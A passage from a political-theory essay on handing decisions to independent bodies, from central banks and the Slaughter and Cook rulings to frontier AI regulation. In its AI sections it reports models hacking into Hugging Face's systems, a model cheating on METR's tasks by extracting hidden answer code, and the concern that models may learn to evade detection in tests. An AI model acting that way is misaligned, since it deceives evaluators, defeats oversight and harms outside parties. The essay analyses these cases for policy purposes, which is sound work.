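On their own, expertise, long horizons and commitment problems would justify taking too many decisions away from legislators, including the budget. The condition about distribution keeps the budget with legislators. It also somewhat weakens the case for independent central banks, but interest rates redistribute mostly as a side effect, while much of a tax code exists to decide who pays. For tools with larger distributive effects, such as some bond purchases, Money and Banking recommends tighter limits.

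A decision may also stop qualifying. In 2017 the economist Lawrence Summers told Tucker that the usual case for central bank independence had lost its force because inflation was too low rather than too high. Tucker's answer is that elected politicians would have found it hard to provide the stimulus economies needed after 2008, because savers dislike low interest rates and tend to vote. Inflation has since returned, which weakens Summers's argument but also shows that circumstances change. A legislature should therefore review its reasons for delegating periodically.

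### The parts of independence

Tucker counts an agency as independent only if it controls its own policy tools, its members have secure jobs, and politicians do not vote on its budget every year. A law can provide some of these protections and leave out the others.

| Part | What it prevents | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared or impartial appointment | One politician fills the body with allies | A party's appointees draw the map their party wants |
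| Long, staggered terms | One government replaces most members at once | Members decide with their reappointment in mind |
| Protection from dismissal | Politicians punish an unwelcome decision | A president fires the chief statistician over a jobs report |
| Secure budget | Politicians apply pressure through funding | Statistics get worse although nobody falsifies them |
| Precise mandate | Members choose their own goals | Unelected people settle political disagreements |
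| Open, slow override | Politicians interfere secretly or in haste | Ministers lean on the body in private, or nobody can correct it |

Independence depends less on the length of a term than on how many terms end during one government. The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so one term ends every two years, and a president can normally count on filling only two seats in four years. On a five-member commission with staggered seven-year terms, a term ends about every 17 months, so a president can expect to fill two or three seats in four years, and three is a majority. Resignations can open more seats on either body.

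Tucker wants two separate authorities to agree on each appointment. He also wants a committee of equals to make the decisions, partly because its members can stop a colleague from substituting her own goals for the legislature's. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, had secure funding from the Federal Reserve but a single director instead of a committee. After the 2016 election, the president's budget director took over as acting head, and Money and Banking describes sharp political changes there.

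A vague mandate makes appointments more important. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, must protect investors, keep markets fair and help firms raise capital. The law does not rank these goals, so a new chair can change policy by emphasizing different ones. If the legislature ranks the goals itself, the choice of chair matters less.

The override is the hardest part to design, because the reasons for delegating conflict. Majone compared an independent regulator to a trustee, who must be free to resist the wishes of whoever appointed him. People would have little reason to believe a central bank's promises if politicians could quickly overrule it, but politicians who could never overrule it would lack the ultimate control that Pettit requires. A slow override preserves some credibility and some control. Tucker would write the override into the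 statute and require politicians to use it openly. He would also settle in advance who may extend a body's powers in a crisis, so that nobody can suspend its independence informally.

### Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided two cases about protection from dismissal. Rebecca Slaughter was one of five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. A statute allowed the president to remove her only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired her without alleging any of these, saying that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court held by six votes to three that her protection was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection at the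 same commission.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove the officials who use it on his behalf. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and the Court considers all of this executive power. Roberts relied partly on Madison, who told the first Congress that officials should depend on the president, and the president on the community.

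Roberts also argued that voters need to know whom to blame when officials use power badly. He added that commissions outside the president's control are still political, since they tend to become more subservient to Congress. Tucker had already noticed this weakness. By his definition, the FTC was not independent even before the ruling, because Congress voted on its budget every year. But he would give an agency that deserved independence a secure budget, whereas the Court gave the president control.

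Blame is a weak check on a single dismissal because voters choose a president only once every four years and have to weigh the firing of a trade commissioner against wars, taxes and everything else he has done. Republican theorists would add that officials who can lose their jobs at any moment have a reason to please the president even if he never fires anyone. The three dissenting justices objected on legal grounds, pointing out that the Constitution does not mention removal specifically and that Congress has created independent commissions since 1887 (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026).

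The other case concerned Lisa Cook, the Federal Reserve governor whom Trump tried to fire in August 2025. He accused her of making false statements in mortgage applications before she joined the board, which she denies. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court refused by five votes to four to let him remove her while her lawsuit continued. The law allows a president to dismiss a governor "for cause", and the majority held that he must first give her notice of the evidence and a chance to answer it.

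The majority also said courts may review the president's reasons, and that "cause" sets a substantial threshold. Whether a president has cause depends partly on how serious the misconduct was and whether it had any connection with the governor's duties. Otherwise a president could use any past misstep as a pretext, and governors would know this when they voted on interest rates. The Court did not decide whether Trump has cause to remove Cook.

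The Court upheld the Federal Reserve's protection because the bank follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Alexander Hamilton wanted private directors to run the First Bank because he feared that suspicion of political manipulation would destroy its credit. His reasoning resembles the modern argument about promises. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter* but dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). *Takeaways from the Supreme Court’s decisions expanding Trump’s firing power* (Fritze and Cole, 2026) quotes Slaughter's complaint that "somehow Wall Street is special".

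Tucker's conditions would give a better reason to treat the two bodies differently. The Federal Reserve has an obvious commitment problem, while the FTC has to decide for itself which business practices are "unfair". But a new body with an equally serious commitment problem might not get the same protection, because it would have no eighteenth-century predecessor.

Dozens of agencies have protections like the FTC's, and these are now legally precarious. The Court did not settle the position of some specialised courts. It also noted that powers to investigate and inform may not be executive, which might leave room to protect a chief statistician, although the Court did not say so. Its reasoning concerns the president's constitutional powers, so it does not directly affect state bodies such as Michigan's redistricting commission.

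Congress could respond by requiring a minimum number of agency members for any decision, or a majority large enough to need votes from both parties. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules might slow an agency down or stop it from acting. Congress could also take back powers it had delegated, but the president could veto the bill.

Cook's right to a hearing has given her limited protection so far. In October 2026 Trump appointed a committee to advise him on whether he had cause to dismiss her. Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) reports that one of its three members is his economic policy assistant. Cook had voted for September's rate rise, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. A president who wants to fill a governor's seat is poorly placed to judge her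 conduct. The committee scheduled a closed hearing for 14 December, and her lawyer says she will not attend unless the White House meets certain conditions. She can still ask the courts to review any dismissal.

### The delegates' own interests

Members of arm's-length bodies may want prestige, a bigger budget or a well-paid job afterwards in the industry they regulate.

The evidence on later jobs is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in a 2018 working paper that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally pursued cases harder, perhaps to show off their skill. Future employers may value either friendly officials or tough ones. Earlier jobs appear to matter too. The political scientist Christopher Adolph argued in a 2013 book that central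 bankers from private finance tend to be stricter about inflation than those from government.

A single long, non-renewable term removes members' incentive to please whoever would decide on their reappointment, but every member will eventually need another job or retire. A legislature can ban members from working in the industry for some years after they leave, but it may then have to pay them more or recruit people who know less about the industry.

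Tucker relies on esteem to keep members loyal to their goal, but this requires that outsiders can see how well they do. Anyone can compare inflation with a central bank's target. But bank supervisors say they cannot publish what they know about a particular bank's condition, so outsiders may not learn that supervision was poor until the bank fails. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and thinks it is inconsistent with democratic values.

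Pettit's best reply is to compare the delegates' interests with the politicians', a comparison that Vermeule's objection also requires. A boundary commissioner has much less at stake than a legislator, but an inspector who will probably go on to work for one of the three firms he inspects has an interest in nearly every decision he makes. Giving him a decision would replace a legislator's interest in re-election with an interest in future employment, which might be worse.

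### Who decides what to hand over

The politicians who decide which powers to delegate also have their own interests at stake. Alesina and Tabellini predict that they will keep control of redistributive policies, whether or not that is best, because such policies help them win elections. Tucker thinks that the degree of independence an American agency gets rarely follows any principle and usually results from a balance of forces.

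Tucker gives the example of Britain, where a new Labour government made the Bank of England independent in 1997. Labour may have acted partly out of self-interest. If voters trust the right more on inflation, a left-wing party has a reason to take interest rates out of politics, while a right-wing party has a reason to keep them there. Many political scientists would have expected the reform to come from the Conservatives, since financial firms dislike inflation and tend to support the right. Tucker thinks such a reform lasts only if it brings general benefits, and this one let the government borrow more cheaply because lenders worried less about inflation.

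Politicians may also delegate a decision to avoid blame for it, which can serve the common good. From 1988, Congress used independent commissions to choose which military bases to close. Members could agree that the country had too many bases and still fight to keep the one at home, so the law allowed Congress to reject only the whole list, which it never did. Congress had decided openly to close bases, and the commissions applied that decision. Delegating to avoid blame is worse when politicians have not made the main choice themselves. If a parliament told a sentencing commission only to be "fair", its members would avoid saying how severe punishment should be.

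A government that expects to lose power may also try to bind its successors. In Hungary after 2010, the governing Fidesz party gave nine-year terms to its appointees on the media regulator and to the chief prosecutor. Long terms and protection from dismissal helped Fidesz keep its influence, although the same rules can protect impartial officials elsewhere.

Some safeguards help against both dangers. A new body could start work only after the next election, so its creators can't be sure who will be in office when it does. The opposition could have a say in the first appointments. Voters can sometimes create the body themselves, as they did in Michigan. These safeguards don't guarantee good motives, but they reduce what legislators gain by delegating for bad reasons.

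### A checklist

Before handing over a decision, a legislature could ask seven questions. If the answer to any of the first five is no, the legislature should keep the decision and ask for advice in public. The last two concern how to build the body that would take over the decision.

1. Can anyone identify the interest, passion or commitment problem that would distort this decision?
2. Can the legislature set a goal precise enough for outsiders to check?
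3. Do people broadly agree on that goal, or at least on which motives should not count?
4. Can elected politicians keep the big choices about values and about who gains or loses?
5. Is there good reason, preferably from similar transfers, to expect the delegates' own interests to do less harm than the politicians'?
6. Do the rules on appointment, terms, dismissal and budget protect the body from everyone its decisions might upset?
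7. Can elected politicians override the body openly, but not overnight?

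## Which decisions about frontier AI resemble the protected ones

A legislature makes AI policy through separate decisions about which developers must test their models, what they must publish, when they must stop, and what they pay if something goes wrong. An arm's-length body might suit one of these decisions and not another, just as a country can have an independent central bank and still leave taxes to politicians. Each decision therefore has to pass the checklist separately.

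Four AI decisions resemble electoral boundaries, official statistics, interest rates and sentencing. Three others have more in common with the budget.

| Decision | Temptation | Agreed standard | Can outsiders measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models to regulate (boundaries) | Spare a favoured company | Partly: nobody should move the line to suit one company | Computing power fairly well, danger poorly |
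| What to publish about tests and incidents (statistics) | Flatter the company or the government | Yes: accuracy | Only with access to company records |
| Whether a developer must keep a promise to pause (interest rates) | Break the promise once a valuable model is nearly ready | Weak: people disagree about what should trigger a pause | Poorly |
| How to punish a company after an incident (sentencing) | Appease public anger, or protect a national champion | Partly: worse conduct deserves a heavier penalty | Harm often, carelessness sometimes |
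| How much risk to accept | Promise safety and rapid progress together | No | Poorly |
| Military use | Gain an advantage over rivals in secret | No | Rarely |
| Who shares the gains | Reward one's own voters | No | Fairly well |

### Which models to regulate

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, so a developer cares a good deal about whether its model is classified this way. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, which are single pieces of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

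A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations needed to train a language model by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is under the line, but another two trillion tokens would put it just over. The developer therefore has much the same interest in where the line is set as a legislator has in which suburbs fall inside her district.

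Legislators don't lose their own seats if the threshold moves, so their temptation is less direct than in redistricting, but they may still want to protect a company at home. In late 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of such models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France had a developer of its own, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The three governments may sincerely have thought that strict rules would leave Europe behind, but sincerity doesn't distinguish their case from redistricting, since legislators who draw their own districts can also be sincere.

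The Act divides these decisions roughly as Pettit might want. Legislators set the first threshold and told the Commission to amend it as the technology changes. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block an amendment within three months. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, 2025). The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

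Under *Recital 111* in the Act's preamble, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and of the risk it poses. This gives the European Commission a more definite goal than most redistricting commissions have. But computing power is much easier to measure than danger, and the relation between the two keeps changing. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given capability each year, a model that took 2 × 10^25 operations would have an equally capable successor two years later that took 5 × 10^24 and escaped the presumption. Cheaper chips would also push some fairly harmless models above the threshold.

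Leaving the threshold unchanged therefore favours some companies too. Americans redraw districts after each census because people move, and a regular review would likewise keep the AI threshold up to date. It would also make it harder for a company to ask for a change only when its own model was about to cross the threshold. The case for delegating this decision is fairly good, provided that legislators specify the kinds of harm the threshold is meant to address.

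### Publishing tests and incident reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale used for this figure, developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where people do everything, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic used its own models to rate its work from Slack messages and other internal records.

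Anthropic didn't have to publish this number, and few companies publish anything like it. But it is reporting on its own conduct, as a finance ministry would be if it compiled the inflation rate. A minister nearly always wants unemployment to look low, whereas Anthropic could be tempted to err in either direction, so readers don't know which way to correct for bias. A high automation figure might impress its investors and strengthen its case for regulation, while a low one might calm people who fear that companies are losing control of their models.

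The same announcement covered Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In August the monitor checked more than a billion of the agents' decisions and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week and passed about 50 of them to human reviewers. Only someone who could read the other records would know whether 50 was enough. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

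Definitions are as troublesome here as they were for unemployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary safety policy, recommends much stronger protections once AI automates AI research. One sign of this would be AI research progressing twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automation. In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose the rate of progress would have halved without AI, but AI restored it to its old level. AI would then account for half of all progress without the threshold being crossed.

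Anthropic wants this rule to catch the point at which progress starts to accelerate, because a steady rate may stay steady. It also published the change. But a statistical office would not leave this kind of revision to the minister whose record it was measuring, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR objected that AI might speed up research substantially before automating it fully, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers when surveying people about such speed-ups.

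Governments have their own stake in these figures. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". An official who could lose her job over a bad employment report could lose it just as easily for reporting that an AI model is dangerous. A body that collects test results and incident reports would therefore need protection from ministers as well as developers.

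Pettit's argument best fits the decision about which facts on frontier AI to publish. People who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI can agree that the facts should be accurate, and publishing them leaves legislators free to decide what to do. An independent body could choose its own tests and definitions and publish the figures that companies would prefer to leave out.

### Keeping a promise to pause

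Anthropic promised in its earlier policy that if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, it would stop developing and deploying them until it could. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, though GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* stresses that the company did not lower any protections it already had. Semafor quotes a board member who contrasted the new approach with tying oneself "to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up because he knew he would want to steer towards the sirens. Andrea gave away her keys for the same reason, knowing what she would want at midnight.

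This can be read as time inconsistency. A promise to pause is easy to make while the dangerous model is years away, and it may reassure legislators or attract employees who worry about safety. It becomes harder to keep when the model is nearly finished and customers are waiting. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. If that view spreads, even a company that intended to pause would gain little by promising to, much as a government that means to keep inflation low gains little by saying so when nobody believes it.

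Anthropic explains the change differently. It argues that the danger depends on what all developers do, and that if one paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are equally likely to build a dangerous model first. The chance of disaster is 4% if the careful one is first and 10% if the careless one is, or 7% overall. If the careful developer pauses, the careless one will be first, and the risk rises to 10%. If both had to meet the careful developer's standard, the risk would fall to 4%.

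The argument depends on the careless developer carrying on exactly as before. If it cuts corners mainly because a rival is close behind, it might slow down once the rival had paused. If the risk from the careless developer then fell to 6%, the pause would reduce the overall risk from 7% to 6%. Anthropic describes the situation it fears as likely but concedes in its policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the company withdrew its promise based on a prediction of how other companies would behave.

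Time inconsistency and competition call for different remedies. Rogoff's strict banker can make one country's promise believable whatever other countries do. An outside body with power over Anthropic alone could make Anthropic's promise believable, but by Anthropic's reasoning this might increase the danger. Californians faced a similar problem in 2025, when they voted to replace their commission's map in response to the new Texas map. Only a body with authority over all the leading developers would solve the problem for AI. Anthropic accepts this in its policy, which recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough.

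The company still makes some conditional promises. If it clearly leads its competitors in building a highly capable model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors in that position have strong safety measures, it will match them, and delay until it can. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

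But Anthropic decides whether it is in the lead. It can also change the rules quickly. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to protect its mission. The company only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't need to give even Andrea's twenty-four hours' notice. It revised the policy four times between February and July 2026. Some of these changes strengthened outside review, so quick amendments don't always weaken the policy. Still, other people can't rely much on a promise that one party can change overnight.

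### Punishing a company after an incident

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, found that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Pettit thinks vivid events of this kind can start a bidding war between politicians. Polls that autumn found plenty of concern.

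An October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society. Almost three-quarters saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, and a third saw a high risk of human extinction. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including about half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats. Few thought either party had an advantage in handling it, so both have an opportunity to promise a tougher approach.

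It would be hasty to call this popular passion, because a poll taken after an incident doesn't show that the incident changed anyone's mind. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes worries about jobs as long-standing. Its mid-September survey of 2,051 adults also found that people wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it altogether. They hoped for medical breakthroughs and thought companies and government should manage the technology together. These answers sound more like a weighing of risks and benefits than passion.

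Not all politicians have rushed to impose strict rules. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for regulation and a slower pace in September, Trump rejected new rules. Strong feelings can also favour lax rules. Most people in the CBS poll thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and politicians can use fear of a foreign rival to dismiss safety rules as easily as they can use fear of rogue machines to demand them. As with Ann, Ben and Mary's bridge, there may be a majority for slowing down and a majority for staying ahead, with no obvious way to satisfy both.

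Anger after an AI incident may also be better informed than anger after a murder. A state that gives thousands of offenders community service each year can estimate how often one of them will commit a terrible crime, so it learns almost nothing from a single case. Nobody has records like that for AI. Suppose one group of experts thinks that an AI system will break into an outside company about once in a hundred years, another thinks about once in five, and a legislator thinks both are equally likely to be right. If a break-in happens in the first year, she should be about 95% confident that the second group is right. A sharp change of policy after one event could then be reasonable.

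She would still do well to wait for an investigation, because the cause might be a mistake that is easy to correct. Legislators can also settle the scale of penalties before anyone knows which company will face them. The EU's AI Act caps fines on developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and leaves the Commission to set the amount in each case. Guidelines could rank offences by the harm done and the care taken, as Minnesota's sentencing grid ranks crimes. They should probably rank a hidden incident as worse than a reported one, since companies will hide incidents if reporting them brings the heaviest fine.

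The comparison with sentencing is imperfect, because a large company can defend itself far better than most defendants can. It can threaten to move its business abroad or spend millions on the next election.

### Money and foreign competition

AI companies and their investors have a lot to gain from friendly legislators. In the United States they can use super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections. Stan (2026) cites a tracker run by the writer Molly White in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, which puts AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections.

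The money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has had significant backing from Anthropic. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Leading the Future raised $125 million and Public First raised $80 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that they are independent of the groups, and Anthropic stipulated that millions it gave to a nonprofit linked to Public First not be spent on elections.

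The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for the House. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), they spent $21.3 million on his race, about 42% of their primary spending. Public First spent more to support him than Leading the Future spent to oppose him, but he lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety.

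Many of the advertisements did not mention AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes one that praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies and fighting for local jobs. Voters could not have guessed from it which AI policy the sponsors liked, though the congresswoman could easily find out. This is the kind of electoral self-interest that most worries Pettit, because it gives the politician an incentive without any public argument about the policy.

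It is much less clear that the money worked. Most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races lost, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Republicans did badly overall that year, so their defeats are weak evidence about the effect of AI money. By late October only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, perhaps because the industry had become unpopular. As in the Horton case, the money's influence depends on whether politicians believe they could be targeted next. The new Congress's votes will be better evidence of that than the election results.

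The two networks also opposed each other, whereas the households in Pettit's airport example faced no organised opponent. That opposition may prevent either network from getting everything it wants, but it doesn't make the result a fair reflection of the common good, because nobody spent comparable sums on behalf of drivers who expect to lose their jobs to self-driving lorries.

No domestic body can remove the pressure of competition between countries. Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears that China will gain an advantage. If a rival country relaxed its rules, even an impartial regulator would have to consider whether strict rules at home were still justified, and politicians would have a popular reason to override the regulator. Anthropic's policy recommends that countries harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom.

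Foreign competition weakens some of the four comparisons more than others. A national pause is much less useful if other countries don't pause too. Accurate incident reports are useful at home whatever China does, although a government may want to keep details of a security weakness secret. Thresholds and penalties fall in between, since a country with a large market can impose them on any company that wants to sell there.

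### No equivalent of 2% inflation

Some safety regulators have numerical goals, as central banks do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, uses a benchmark of one serious accident to a reactor's core per 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can estimate that risk by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. No one has comparable failure rates for a newly trained AI model.

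METR has tried to measure what models can do, though not how dangerous they are. It gives a model more than a hundred coding tasks that take skilled people from a few minutes to about a day, and estimates the length of task the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

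| How METR scored cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, METR normally counts cheating as failure, which would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with a model Anthropic had already released. But a model that finds a way round the rules has shown some skill, even if it has not done the task. If a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 40 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them would depend on how METR scored cheating.

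METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust, but it still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based partly on other test scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-run trend. That conclusion may well have been right. Experts can reach a sensible judgment without a reliable number, but outsiders then have trouble telling whether they did their job, which is close to what Tucker calls a "trust us" regime.

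Better test results may not be good news. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehave much less in tests, METR might become more worried, since the models may have learned to avoid detection. Price statistics do not normally have this problem, because shop prices do not usually change in response to being recorded.

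A legislature could avoid numbers by requiring each developer to make a convincing case that its model is safe. Anthropic recommends this approach in its policy, and admits that one party's view of a good assessment "may be very different from another's". Whoever judged these cases would have much more discretion than a central bank that follows an inflation target. Two honest boards could read the same case and reach opposite conclusions, and a voter could not easily tell which had followed its mandate.

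The lack of a target is less of a problem for reporting on a model than for deciding whether to stop or approve it. A statistical body can publish all three of METR's figures and explain how they differ, as statisticians do with rival measures of unemployment. A body making the decision would have to choose one figure, or set all three aside and rely on its own judgment.

### Decisions that should stay political

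No test can settle how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a new model would probably speed up cancer research but had a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster. Someone with cancer might want it released, while a healthy parent of young children might not. Both would appeal to reasons that others can share. Experts can say whether one in a thousand is a good estimate, but they have no special authority to say whether that risk is too high. If a legislature told a regulator only to keep AI "safe", the regulator's members would decide how much risk is acceptable by voting among themselves, which is what Waldron objects to.

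Decisions about military use don't resemble the protected ones either, partly for similar reasons. Whether a commander may let a machine choose its targets depends on how people weigh soldiers' lives against the danger of killing civilians by mistake. The choice also affects the balance of power between countries. Elected politicians should answer for it. But they may be tempted to hide failures, so an independent inspector could test whether a weapon meets the limits they set, even if she had to report some results to a legislature in private.

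The gains and losses from AI are easier to measure, but measuring them doesn't show how they should be shared. The Los Angeles Times poll found that most Americans want the government to protect the country's workers. A government could do this by retraining workers, taxing AI companies, slowing automation or paying everyone a share of the profits, and each option would benefit different people. Tucker and Majone would leave such choices to elected politicians. An independent office could still estimate how many jobs had been lost, which would make it harder for ministers to choose a convenient number.

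Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models, raise Pettit's airport problem in a new form. People all over the country use the models, but only the neighbours live with the building. In November 2026 American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Some of those sites may have been good, and a commission could compare their noise and water use. But deciding how much a town should put up with for everyone else's benefit, and what it should get in return, means deciding who gains and who loses.

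### The case for an AI regulator

Jamie Susskind, a British barrister, applies republican ideas to technology in his book *The Digital Republic* (2022). He told Digital Trends that the industry's problem is unaccountable power, not a few bad people at the top. In Democracy Paradox's *Jamie Susskind Explains How to Use Republican Ideals to Govern Technology* (2023), he says the problem is "not Zuckerberg or Musk, but the idea of a Zuckerberg or Musk". Republicans make the same objection to a kindly master.

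New Books Network's *Jamie Susskind, "The Digital Republic"* lists Susskind's proposals, including new public bodies and regulators, new rights for the public, new duties for online platforms and codes of conduct for people who work in technology. His argument gives republicans a strong reason to regulate AI companies, but a minister could also hold those companies to account. The case for making the regulator independent of elected politicians also needs Pettit's argument that the minister has a motive to decide badly, such as pleasing a donor or beating a foreign rival.

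Company leaders disagree about how much outside control they need. Altman and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, argued in September that AI companies would pace themselves safely. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that developers should rely on independent evaluators and advisers. A republican would reject leaving the pace to the companies, even if they all behaved well. Relying on independent evaluators and advisers is better, but a company can ignore their advice.

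Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency is no longer enough and that governments need a more substantial role. Anthropic has also called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The same article quotes OpenAI's view that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules. Neither position settles whether ministers or an arm's-length body should apply those rules to a particular model. The regulator would oversee both companies, and an established developer may gain if costly rules keep out smaller rivals. These interests are a reason not to let the companies write the regulator's mandate, though they don't justify rejecting the proposals.

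Amodei himself raises the well-known objection, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information they need to make good decisions about complicated things. AI companies hold most of the relevant knowledge, and it goes out of date quickly. A law can give the regulator access to models, records and staff, but the regulator still needs people who can understand what it learns, and the people best able to do so may have worked for a developer or hope to. The objection applies at least as strongly to ministers and legislators, who know less and have less time.

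Giles Moss argues in *Digital Regulation and Questions of Legitimacy* that the usual problems of legitimacy for independent regulators may be worse in digital regulation. One reason to think he is right about AI is that a regulator that blocked a popular model could not point to an agreed numerical target, as a central bank can. It would have to defend a judgment about risk that nobody had voted for and few could check.

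The objection is strongest against a single regulator that decides everything from reporting rules to acceptable risk. It is weaker against a body that only collects and publishes incident reports, or one that reviews a threshold using criteria the legislature has already ranked. Separate bodies might duplicate some work and compete for the same few experts. But a legislature could create the reporting body first, while people still disagreed about pauses, and use its findings to decide whether to grant any of the other powers.

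## How independent today's AI bodies are

The bodies that oversee or test frontier AI today are much less independent than a good central bank. Most are part of a government department, and the newest American arrangement relies on auditors who work for the companies they check.

| Body | Who chooses its leaders or members | Who pays | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget, through the Commission | Investigate developers, whom the Commission can fine |
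| EU scientific panel | European Commission | European Commission | Advise and raise alerts |
| UK AI Security Institute | Science department | Science department | Test models and advise |
| US testing center (CAISSI) | The administration | Congress | Test models and advise |
| US Super Intelligence Force | The president | Federal government | Coordinate policy and report to the president |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The company they audit | Presumably the company | Report to a committee of the company's board |

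In nearly every row, whoever chooses these people can also dismiss them or decline to renew their terms.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act defines it as a function of the European Commission rather than a separate agency, and the Commission set it up in 2024 inside its own department for digital policy. The Commission holds the power to fine developers, which took effect in August 2026.

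Being part of the Commission still puts some distance between the Office and national politicians. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so a French minister who wants to spare a French developer can lobby the Commission but can't give it orders. The European Parliament can remove the Commission only as a whole, by a two-thirds majority.

The Commission, however, also promotes European AI companies and negotiates trade with the United States. If an official wants to fine an American developer but her superiors are worried about tariffs, she has no authority to go ahead without them.

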